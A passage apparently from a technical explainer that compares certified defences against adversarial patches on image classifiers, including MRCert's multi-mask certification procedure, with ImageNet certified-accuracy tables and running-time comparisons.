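CertMask may not be faster either, because it uses far more masks than PatchCleanser. Its computation grows linearly with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows quadratically. But CertMask needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images for a 2% patch, according to its formula, compared with at most 666 for PatchCleanser's default grid. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

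### MRCert: images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser certifies images that the defender knows to be clean, but the defender does not know this in deployment. The defender can still run the two-mask test with the classifier's prediction in place of the true label. However, if a patch has already changed that prediction, a mask that hides the patch changes it back. The predictions then disagree, so the image gets no certificate, even if PatchCleanser has recovered the right label.

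*MRCert*, from October 2026, solves this with more masks. It goes through these steps:

1. If no pair of masks changes the classifier's answer, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and return that label.
3. If there is none, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks.
4. If that fails too, return the answer for the unmasked image.

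An image is certified if the classifier's prediction stays the same under any three masks, or if at least one mask gives a label that stays the same when any three more are added. The additional masks are necessary because the proof has to cover every image that differs from the input only inside one patch-sized square, and if the input already has a patch, some of those images have two.

If a clean image keeps its correct label under any four masks, every patched version of it will also get the correct label and a certificate. The table shows how many ImageNet images meet this condition for a 32-pixel patch. The voting defence is recent and uses 19-pixel columns.

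| Defence | Clean | Certified | Certified even after any patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| Column voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy is 14 points lower than PatchCURE's. For 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified 57.8% of clean images, and 38.7% would still have a certificate after any such patch. In a test with real 16-pixel patches on 500 images, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the images that fooled the undefended classifier, while PatchCURE certified none of them.

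### Where bounded evidence still helps

Defences that bound local evidence no longer achieve the highest certified accuracy, and since PatchCURE they have not been the most accurate at full speed either. PatchCURE also relies on small receptive fields to confine the patch, but it removes the affected scores instead of limiting them.

Clipping and voting can certify images that may already be patched, because their test also works with the predicted label, and they need no extra runs of the network. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics processor, while BagCert's ordinary certificates took about seven minutes on different hardware. But the accuracy of clipping and voting is low, because a patched image must have enough evidence left to survive a second patch. Column voting meets this requirement for 12.1% of ImageNet images. Clipped BagNet would do worse,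 since it certifies only 7.1% of them even when they are clean.

With fixed clip bounds, a clipped classifier also gives the same label whatever patch the defender assumes, and the local scores from one run are enough to calculate certificates for any patch size or shape afterwards. The defender can therefore find the largest patch for which each image's label is certified. PatchCleanser requires the defender to choose masks for an expected patch size before classifying an image, and its guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger.
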